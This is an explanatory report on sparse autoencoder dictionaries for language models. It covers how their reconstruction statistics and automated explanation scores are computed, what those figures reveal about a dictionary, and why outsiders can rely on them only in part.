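# What automated interpretability scores and latent statistics reveal about a sparse autoencoder dictionary

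## Sparse autoencoder dictionaries and the numbers published about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person might be able to describe. Each part is a *latent*, and the full set of an autoencoder's latents is its *dictionary*. A dictionary can hold sixteen thousand latents or more than thirty million. Nobody reads them all, so developers publish summary figures: how many latents fire at a time, how much of the original activity the autoencoder can rebuild, what share of the latents never fire, and how well short written descriptions predict when the latents fire. Most people outside the developer can see the dictionary as a whole only through these figures.

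Two groups brought the method to language models in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied it to small open models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, applied it to a model with a single layer. Within a year, dictionaries had grown to millions of latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained one with 34 million on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. Public releases now cover every layer of whole model families. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from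 the Chinese Qwen family.

### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list contains 768 numbers in the small model GPT-2 and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B, and later layers compute their own lists from it. In an introduction for general readers, Anthropic describes activations as a long list of numbers without a clear meaning.

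Interpreting neurons one at a time, by collecting the text on which each is strongly active and naming the pattern, usually fails. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

One likely cause is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, and store more concepts than it has neurons. These concepts interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as few of them are present at once. If large models work this way, which is still a hypothesis, the units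 worth interpreting are directions, and researchers have to find them from the activations alone. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether a model really consists of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

Write the activation on one token as a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers. The autoencoder turns it into $M$ latent activations, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and then tries to get $x$ back:

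$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each latent has a row of weights in $W_{enc}$ that measures how strongly $x$ points in a certain direction, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative results to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a fixed direction, stored as a column of $W_{dec}$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant.

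Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In the original form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second adds up the latent activations, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily they count. The second term matters because a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could otherwise rebuild $x$ in endlessly many ways, most of them meaningless. Penalising activation pushes the network towards reconstructions that use few latents. It also invites a trick (tiny activations multiplied by very long directions), so developers fix the length of the directions or include it in the penalty. Newer designs control the count directly. Gao and colleagues keep the *k* largest latent activations on each token and zero the rest, a design called TopK, and McDougall and colleagues penalise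 departures from a target number of active latents.

Suppose a toy dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6), for activations of two numbers. The encoder rows equal the directions, every encoder bias is −1, the decoder bias is zero, and $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero. On a token with activation (4, 1), the first latent is 4 − 1 = 3, the second is 1 − 1 = 0, and the third is zero because its value before $\sigma$ is negative. The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0).

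| Token | Activation | Latent activations | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 2 |
| B | (1, 3) | 0, 2, 0 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| C | (3, 3) | 2, 2, 0 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| D | (−4, −3) | 0, 0, 4 | (−3.2, −2.4) | 1 |

### L0 and explained variance

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. In the toy case the counts are 1, 1, 2 and 1, so L0 is 1.25. In a TopK dictionary, L0 is mostly a design choice the developer made before training rather than a finding. For example, *Qwen-Scope* offers dictionaries with L0 set to 50 and 100.

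Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error of a trivial guess, namely always predicting the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The average of the four toy activations is (1, 1). Their squared distances from it are 9, 4, 8 and 41, which add up to 62, and the squared errors add up to 7. Explained variance is therefore 1 − 7/62, or 89%. Some developers publish the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus the explained variance.

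Token D alone supplies 41 of the 62. If D is left out and the average recomputed, explained variance on A, B and C falls to 18%, although the dictionary and its errors on those tokens are unchanged. The result also depends on the formula. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the error in the numerator, so an error that is the same on every token does not lower explained variance. The error on A, B and C is always (1, 1), so by that formula the toy dictionary explains 100% of their variance. Training would normally absorb a constant error into the decoder bias, so real dictionaries should show a much smaller gap between the formulas. A reader comparing two published percentages still needs to know which formula each developer used.

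The problem with token D also occurs at full scale. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few extremely large values put most of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly. The error on everything else nearly disappears from the percentage because it is divided by a total that the dominant direction has inflated. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Not every release has this problem. The unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was typically only 2 to 5% larger than the overall one for the first Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, but about double for Gemma Scope 2.

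### A latent and the feature it may capture

In this report, a *feature* is a concept that the model is supposed to represent, such as Arabic script or a legal citation, and a *latent* is a unit of the autoencoder. McDougall and colleagues use "latent" to keep the two apart, but much of the earlier literature uses "feature" for both. The "34 million features" of Templeton and colleagues are latents, and 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

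Even a good latent matches its feature only loosely. Bricken and colleagues studied one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded similarly. Yet the latent failed to fire on several instances of the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic-script latent fired instead, and its correlation with a direct test for Arabic text was 0.74. "The Arabic feature" is a fair summary of what the latent responds to, but it is an interpretation, as is the name given to any other latent in a dictionary.

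### What a good dictionary would be

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide training but had "yet to find anything satisfactory". Two years later, McDougall and colleagues reported that there was still no consensus on a reliable quality metric. One reason is that people want at least four different things from a dictionary.

Developers may want readable latents, meaning that a short description covers when each one fires. They may also want faithful reconstruction. Explained variance measures this on the activations themselves, but, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, it doesn't measure how the remaining error affects the model's output. Developers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. One common metric is *loss recovered*,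 which is 100% if the model predicts as well as before and 0% if it does no better than with the activation replaced by zeros.

A more ambitious aim is to recover the features that the model itself uses. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, defines quality as how closely latent directions line up with meaningful features, but notes that nobody knows the true features of a language model. Researchers can therefore measure recovery only on artificial data built from known directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), for instance, pairs latents one-to-one with the true directions and averages how closely the pairs align.

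Lastly, a dictionary may be good because it is useful, for example for removing a piece of knowledge from a model or a spurious correlation from a classifier. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 dictionaries in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations, and found that gains on the usual proxy measures did not reliably carry over to practical tasks. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, did slightly worse on those proxies but substantially better at separating concepts.

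A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without revealing their structure. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, but would reveal no structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Three of the four autoencoder designs they trained explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions; BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3. The fourth, plain TopK, found 99.9% of them. High explained variance can therefore occur with nearly complete recovery or almost none, at least on data this simple, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many directions an autoencoder found.

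### The published statistics and four tests for them

Papers and releases also report figures other than L0, explained variance and loss recovered. An *explanation score* measures how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. One language model, the explainer, writes the description, and another, the scorer, makes the predictions. *Dead latents* do not fire, or hardly fire, on a stated amount of text, while *dense latents* fire on a large fraction of tokens; each is reported as a share of all latents. *Feature splitting* occurs when one feature is spread over several narrower latents, often as dictionaries get larger. *Feature absorption* occurs when a general latent does not fire in some cases because a more specific latent carries the general feature there. The absorption rate is how often this happens in a chosen set of concepts.

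Any of these numbers becomes a *disclosure quantity* when a developer publishes it so that outsiders can judge an analysis. It must then meet a higher standard than a number used to guide a training run, because an engineer who doubts a number can inspect the dictionary, while an outsider may have only the number. Four tests show how far outsiders can rely on it.

Recomputing a published figure requires the model, the dictionary, the evaluation text and the exact procedure. Templeton and colleagues reported fewer than 300 active latents per token and at least 65% of variance explained for Claude 3 Sonnet, a proprietary model whose size they did not disclose, so outsiders cannot check either figure. Google released the weights of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, and McDougall and colleagues state that they used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens with special tokens removed. But the text came from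 the distribution of Gemma 3's pretraining data, so anyone without access to that data has to substitute other text.

Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, threshold, scoring model and handling of unusual tokens, should not decide the result. For *Qwen-Scope*, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the overall unexplained fraction at the layers they tested. After they dropped the 0.8% of activations with extreme size, the two fractions were almost equal. The Qwen developers had also dropped extreme activations in training but did not specify the cutoff.

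A meaningful score should exceed that of a null baseline, which is a deliberately uninformative comparison such as a random network. Replacing an activation with zeros is a weak baseline because it damages a model's predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction recovers most of the loss. The GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to this baseline. But by the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the reconstruction inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

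An average can be accurate and still describe only the latents or features that dominate it, not the whole dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial features, making some common and others rare, as in real text. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Each design recovered mostly the most frequent features. The large majority of features were rare, and they contributed so little to the total variance that missing them hardly lowered the score.

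## How explanations of latents are written and scored

The explainer writes its description from passages where a latent fires, and the scorer then predicts, from the description alone, how the latent behaves on other passages. Researchers have used at least half a dozen versions of this test, and the same score means different things in different versions.

### Describing one latent

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the procedure with a latent that fires on words such as "return" and "retreat". They ran the model over ten million tokens of text and recorded the activations of every latent. For each latent, they showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it fired. Markers surrounded the activating tokens, and the strength of each activation was listed after the passage.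 The passages for this latent included "will return to about its" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as firing on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal. The scorer then used this description to judge five new fragments. The correct answer was to accept fragments such as "We needed to go back to" and reject "baritone Christopher Dylan".

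Paulo and colleagues expected passages this short to produce poor descriptions of latents that respond to longer stretches of text. They also prompted the explainer to be concise and not to list several possible interpretations. Describing a million latents this way cost about $200, and scoring the descriptions cost more.

### Simulation scoring

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation, the oldest scoring method. Bills and colleagues developed it for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and researchers later applied it to latents. GPT-4 served as both explainer and scorer. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the procedure. The explainer saw five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was especially active, with each token's activation given as a whole number from 0 to 10. Bills and colleagues set negative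 activations to zero and rescaled the rest to this range. The scorer then saw only the explainer's description and a new excerpt, and predicted each token's activation on the same scale.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

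It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, about 0 when the two are unrelated, and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. Here is an invented case for the movement latent:

| Token | They | soon | retreated | north | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The averages are 2 and 3. The products of the deviations add up to 50, and the squared deviations add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation is 50/√(48 × 80), or 0.81. The scorer wrongly predicted activity on "north" and missed the weak activation on "again", but the score is still high because "retreated" alone contributes 42 of the 50. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so halving every prediction would still give 0.81.

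Most neurons scored poorly on this measure. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary for general readers, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8.

Bills and colleagues also used a more direct test, called ablation scoring. They replaced a neuron's activations in the running model with the simulated ones and compared the resulting change in the model's output with the change from fixing the neuron at its average. This took too much computation for routine use. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the correlation between simulated and real activations was a reasonable proxy for the ablation score, and people preferred the descriptions that scored higher.

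A later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), was much less favourable. It tested whether a neuron fires on all the text that refers to the concept in its description and on no other text, and whether the neuron passes that concept on to the model's output. Even the GPT-4 descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". A description can evidently correlate well with activations on a small sample and still poorly describe what the neuron does.

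### Top-activating or random text

The text on which the scorer makes its predictions strongly affects the score. Bills and colleagues used either five random excerpts or a mixture of five random and five top-activating ones. Random excerpts are more representative of how the latent behaves in ordinary use. But five excerpts of 64 tokens contain only 320 tokens, so a latent that is active on 0.01% of tokens would fire in roughly one such test out of thirty. In the rest, its actual activations would all be zero, which leaves the correlation undefined. Adding top-activating excerpts solves this problem but over-represents strong activations.

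Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixture when they applied simulation to sparse autoencoders. Their protocol has five steps:

1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and recorded the latent's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. From the 20 fragments with the highest activations, they gave five to GPT-4, together with the numbers, and asked for a description.
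3. GPT-3.5 read the description and predicted the activations on ten more fragments, five of them highly activating and five random. It replaced GPT-4 here because OpenAI's public interface supplied the token probabilities that simulation needs only for GPT-3.5.
4. The correlation over these 640 tokens became the latent's score.
5. They skipped any latent whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

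The first five latents of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the latent that scored 0.55 as firing on the letter W and words beginning with it. The description of the latent that scored −0.11 was "actions performed by a subject or object", which is so vague that it fits almost any sentence.

The skipping rule removes latents that fire in fewer than 0.04% of fragments, so the average score does not cover the rarest latents in the dictionary. The random fragments had to contain some variation in activation, so the test never included a fragment in which the latent did not fire at all. A description that wrongly predicted activity in such fragments would not score any lower.

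Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring with only random fragments. Scores fell considerably, as they had for Bills and colleagues, but latents still scored higher than neurons and other directions, especially in early layers. They argued that random samples this small underestimate the true correlation because they seldom include the strong activations that account for most of it. If so, the mixed score is too high and the random score is too low, so papers that report an average need to specify which score they used.

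### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues instead treated a latent's description as a classifier that should separate activating passages from the rest. They did this because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires rather than how strongly.

In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. Suppose it is correct on 40 of 50 activating passages (80%) and 45 of 50 non-activating passages (90%). Its *balanced accuracy* is the average of these two rates, 0.85. A scorer that guessed, or always predicted yes, would get about 0.5.

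An even split of passages is convenient for testing but doesn't represent ordinary text, where a latent might fire in only one passage out of a thousand. In a million passages at that rate, the same scorer would accept 800 of the 1,000 activating passages and a tenth of the other 999,000, which is 99,900. Fewer than 1% of the passages it accepted would activate the latent. A description can therefore score a balanced accuracy of 0.85 even though most of the text it matches doesn't activate the latent.

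In *fuzzing*, the passages have some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the description. The marks are on the tokens where the latent fires in some passages and on the wrong tokens in others. Fuzzing tests whether a description picks out the right words, while detection tests whether it picks out the right passages, so a description can do well on one and badly on the other. One latent fires on "is" in sentences like "This is needed because". The explainer described it as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, in a formal or descriptive tone. This description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits it, but 0.43 on detection, because it is too vague to identify the passages where the latent fires. For another latent, which fires within web addresses, the description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A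 marked link is easy to recognise, but a simulator also has to predict which parts of the link the latent fires on.

### Surprisal, embedding and intervention scoring

Surprisal scoring needs no yes-or-no answers. A language model reads a passage $x$ once after the description $z$ and once after a neutral text $z_0$ ("Various unrelated sentences"), and the researchers compute how much more probable the description makes the passage:

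$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0)$$

A good description should raise the probability of activating passages more than the probability of other passages. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a larger increase than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so guessing would score 0.5. Embedding scoring works the same way, but replaces the increase in probability with the similarity between description and passage, as measured by a small text-embedding model.

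All these methods ask when a latent fires. Intervention scoring asks what it does. Paulo and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the latent's direction while the model wrote a few words, and compared the result with text written without the push. The score is the average difference in how probable the description $z$ seems to the scorer after reading each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(z \mid \text{text with push})] - \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(z \mid \text{text without push})]$$

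Intervention scores are comparable only at the same strength, because a hard enough push makes the effect of almost any latent obvious. Paulo and colleagues measured strength by how far the push shifts the model's next-token probabilities. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple pattern in the text that activated it, but pushing along it made the model write words related to reputation. Across latents, intervention and fuzzing scores were slightly negatively correlated. Some latents with poor explanation scores may therefore have a clear function that a description of their inputs does not capture.

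### What the cheaper tests cost and how far they agree

Simulation is expensive because the scorer must produce a number for every token. For 100 passages, predicting one token at a time takes about 497,000 input tokens and 47,000 output tokens, whereas detection takes 17,000 input tokens and 240 output tokens. A faster form of simulation handles all tokens at once, but it requires probabilities that closed-model providers do not release. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 70B, scoring a dictionary of 34 million latents would cost about $200,000 by detection and over $6 million by token-by-token simulation.

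The comparison of the methods used 800 descriptions of latents from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. Separately, people rated 81 descriptions against about 700 passages on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to accounting for the activating tokens. The correlations below are rank correlations, which equal 1 if two methods put the descriptions in the same order.

| Method | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
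|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 (all at once) or $18,700 (token by token) | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | – | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing is the best substitute for simulation, and its scores agreed with human judgments better than simulation scores did. Detection scores agreed with human judgments about as well as simulation scores, but the two methods rank latents quite differently, so a detection score cannot replace a simulation score. Part of the disagreement between methods is probably due to a weak simulator. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the simulator for a subset of 100 latents, the correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method because each fails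 in different ways.

### What the strongest activations hide

The passages shown to the explainer matter as much as those given to the scorer. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires most strongly on "buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. An explainer given only the strongest activations described only that meaning, while one given passages from the whole activation range also included weaker activations on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. On a test that drew equally from every tenth of the range, the broader description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. The narrow description would have seemed accurate if the test had used only the strongest passages, because nearly all of them would have been about buffers in the ordinary sense.

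The average effect is smaller than this example suggests. Descriptions written from top activations had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, against 0.77 for those written from the whole range. Sampling from the whole range can also lower a latent's score. For a latent that fires on descriptions of food, the explainer identified the pattern from the passages that activated it most strongly, and its description scored 0.89 on detection. Given passages from the whole range, it wrote a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

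*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most evaluations check only whether a description matches the inputs that activate a neuron most. This measures recall (how much of the activating text the description covers) but neglects precision (how much of the text that fits the description actually activates the neuron). EleutherAI, the research group that developed the detection and fuzzing methods, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" has perfect recall but poor precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" has good precision but poor recall because it misses "stop" after "won't". Simulation on activating text favours the first description, because every "stop" in the sample follows "don't" or "won't".

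Detection scoring includes non-activating passages, which in principle should expose a description that is too broad. But Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages seldom contain the word being described, so an overly broad description can still pass. They suggest taking harder negative examples from passages that activate similar latents.

Yes-or-no tests also ignore the strength of an activation. Zhang and Wang propose showing the scorer three passages, with low, medium and high activation, and asking it to rank them using only the description. They tested this on 80 artificial latents, comparing the correct description of each with one that swapped high and medium activation. Ranking gave the correct description the higher score for all 80. Predicting activation on a fixed scale, as in simulation, did so for 67, and yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

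### SAEBench's score

SAEBench uses a form of detection with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as described in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025). For each latent, the procedure selects 12 windows of text around its highest activations, 7 more with a probability that rises with activation, and 10 at random. The judge writes a description from 15 of the activating windows, in which tokens whose activation exceeds 1% of the maximum are highlighted. It then reads the remaining 14 windows (2 top, 2 weighted and 10 random) without highlights and predicts which ones activate the latent. The latent's score is the share of these 14 predictions that are correct, and a dictionary's score is the average over 1,000 latents.

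The SAEBench score is plain accuracy, not balanced accuracy. If the latent doesn't fire on any of the ten random windows, a judge that always answered "none" would score 10/14, or 71%, while its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. A SAEBench score of 0.85 is therefore much closer to what an uninformative judge would get than the 0.85 in the detection example above. With 14 windows, one answer also changes a latent's score by about seven percentage points, so a single latent's score can easily shift when the test is repeated. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of their measures are for comparing dictionaries trained on the same model, which is a more modest use than measuring how readable a dictionary is.

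### Purity

A high explanation score does not show that a latent responds to only one thing. Zhang and Wang note that a latent with five unrelated triggers can score well if the description lists all five. The best-scoring of the five latents from Cunningham and colleagues may be a small example, since its description includes the number 5 and, with weaker activations, personal names and some nouns.

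In cluster analysis, the purity of a group is the share of its members that belong to its most common class. Similarly, a latent's purity is the share of its activating tokens or passages that belong to the concept it matches best. By this definition, the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied has a purity of 81% over all its activations and 98% over the strong ones, so purity depends on which part of the activation range the researcher counts.

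Purity, the share of a latent's activations that fall on one concept, can be measured without a description or a language model as judge. It does require labels, and nobody has labelled every concept in ordinary text. It also doesn't count cases where the concept appears but the latent fails to fire, so a latent that fired only on a single Arabic word would be 100% pure for Arabic. Purity is inflated for common concepts, since a latent that fired at random would be 30% pure for any concept found in 30% of the text. On artificial data with known concepts, Zhang and Wang use a similar measure that corrects for how common each concept is. Their measure checks whether a latent fires within a single concept and does not penalise it for covering only part of that concept.

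### Scoring without a description

The food latent scored 0.89 on detection with one description and 0.54 with another, depending only on which passages the explainer saw. If Paulo and colleagues had tried only the second description, the latent would have looked uninterpretable. An explanation score always depends on both the quality of the description and the interpretability of the latent, so we can't tell from a low score alone which one is the problem.

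Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, score latents without describing them. In their main method, intruder detection, an evaluator sees five short passages. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, while the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. All five have highlighted tokens, chosen at random in the intruder. The evaluator has to find the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The evaluator should be able to find it if the other four passages share a recognisable pattern, even one that is hard to put into words.

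They tried this on 56 latents from four dictionaries for SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter model, and did the human ratings themselves. People found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time among the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, although it usually found the intruder less often. On a smaller set of 40 latents, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's but only 0.69 with the other's.

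Claude's performance on the intruder task had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with human performance on the same task. The description-based scores correlated less strongly with human performance, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Some of this gap is expected, because evaluators tend to agree more when they do the same task. The sample is also small and comes from a single small model. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs much less compute, which uses a small embedding model to check whether activating passages resemble one another. Its correlation with human performance was only 0.48, probably because the embedding model is not very sensitive to which tokens are highlighted.

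Comparing the two kinds of score can show whether a problem lies in the description or in the latent. If people or models reliably find the intruder but the explanation score is low, the description is probably at fault, and a better explainer or a different sample of passages may fix it. If both scores are low, the latent is probably hard to interpret, at least from the text that activates it. A latent like the one for reputation, whose pattern lies mainly in its effect on the output, could score low on both.

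Intruder detection can also test whether a latent responds to the same thing at every activation strength. Paulo and Belrose used five passages that all activated the latent, one of them at a different strength from the other four. If the latent only marked the presence of one concept, nobody should be able to tell which passage was the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among four strongly activating ones 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. It did no better than chance when the four were weak, and worse than chance, at around 13%, when the odd one out was strong. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not on-off markers of a single concept. A description that fits the strongest passages may therefore be wrong about the weaker ones.

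## Four views of what the numbers show

Researchers who compute these figures in similar ways draw different conclusions from them. Some use them to measure a dictionary's quality. Others trust them only for comparing dictionaries of the same model. A third group trusts them only when they beat a random baseline, and a fourth judges a dictionary by whether it does a useful task better than a simpler method. These groups overlap. Neel Nanda, for example, co-wrote SAEBench and two studies in which sparse autoencoders performed worse than simpler methods.

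### Measures of quality that scale

Cunningham and colleagues adopted explanation scores because the scores scale to thousands of latents, and used them to test whether latents are easier to describe than directions found by other methods. They scored 150 directions from each of five sources: a dictionary, the model's individual activation values, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA), and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are as independent of one another as possible.

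The latents' advantage over the alternatives was largest in early layers. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the dictionary had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may work less well in late layers, or that the latents there may be best explained by their effect on the model's output, which is not included in the explainer's input.

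They also compared a dictionary with PCA in a test that needs no descriptions. The model had to complete "Alice gave a snack to" after an opening that mentions Alice and Bob. They replaced Bob with a different name, ran the model on the altered text, and transferred some latent activations from that run into the original one. They then measured how close the predictions came to those for the altered text. Changing the dictionary's latents brought the predictions equally close with fewer and smaller changes than PCA needed. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

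Gao and colleagues wanted measures that track usefulness better than reconstruction does. They collected 61 classification tasks for features that a good dictionary should contain, fitted a simple classifier to each latent, and kept the best result for each task. The best latents clearly outperformed the best individual activation values.

They also reasoned that if a latent stands for something specific, removing it should affect the model's predictions for only a few words. They removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the model's score for every possible token at 16 positions. If $d$ is the list of these $N$ changes, the share of predictions affected is roughly

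$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\lVert d \rVert_1}{\lVert d \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

The measure gives 10% when 10 of 100 entries change equally and the rest stay the same. It gave 10 to 14% for latents in GPT-2 dictionaries and 60% for individual activation values, which is close to the 64% expected for a random list.

These measures generally improved as dictionaries grew. When more latents were active on each token (a higher L0), simple explanations fitted worse, but the classification and removal results improved. Gao and colleagues caution that their classification tasks rest on strong assumptions about which features are natural. They also caution that overly broad descriptions distort explanation scores more as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Explanation scores may therefore be least trustworthy for the largest dictionaries, even though people depend on them most there.

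### Comparisons under fixed conditions

Larger dictionaries can do worse on some measures. Before Karvonen and colleagues added Matryoshka autoencoders to SAEBench, every design they had tested did worse on absorption and on removing spurious correlations as the dictionary grew. The best dictionary also varied with the task. They therefore report a range of measures rather than combining them into a single score, which would hide the trade-offs.

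One measure illustrates why these researchers use most of the measures only to compare dictionaries for the same model. Researchers train classifiers for several categories of text on a model's activations, switch off the latents most relevant to one category, and check whether only that category's classifier loses accuracy. Classifiers for a model with random weights start out much less accurate, so they have less accuracy to lose. A difference in scores between two models may therefore have little to do with the dictionaries.

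Training methods can change how dictionary designs compare, even on the same model. In the first release of SAEBench, the original ReLU design seemed to have less absorption than others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, it had the most. They believe a high share of dead latents caused the earlier result.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the scoring procedure has to stay fixed too. They found that explanation scores varied more with choices such as the evaluation text and the random draw of passages than with the design of the dictionary. They studied only whether repeated tests agree (reliability), not whether the scores capture interpretability (validity). They ask researchers to report the text, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. They want to keep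 using explanation scores, which they consider the most scalable way to interpret individual latents.

If the figures are useful only for comparisons, a developer who publishes one average for one dictionary has told outsiders very little. They would also need the same figure for another dictionary of the same model, from the same scoring procedure. If the model is proprietary, only the developer can supply that second figure.

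### Results that beat a null baseline

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, argue that a measure of interpretability should distinguish what a model learned from patterns that come from the text or the architecture. To check this, they trained dictionaries on copies of the model with random weights. In many tests, these scored about the same as dictionaries trained on the original model. They conclude that a high average score does not guarantee that a dictionary has found features the model learned. They call the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies" and want random baselines to be routine.

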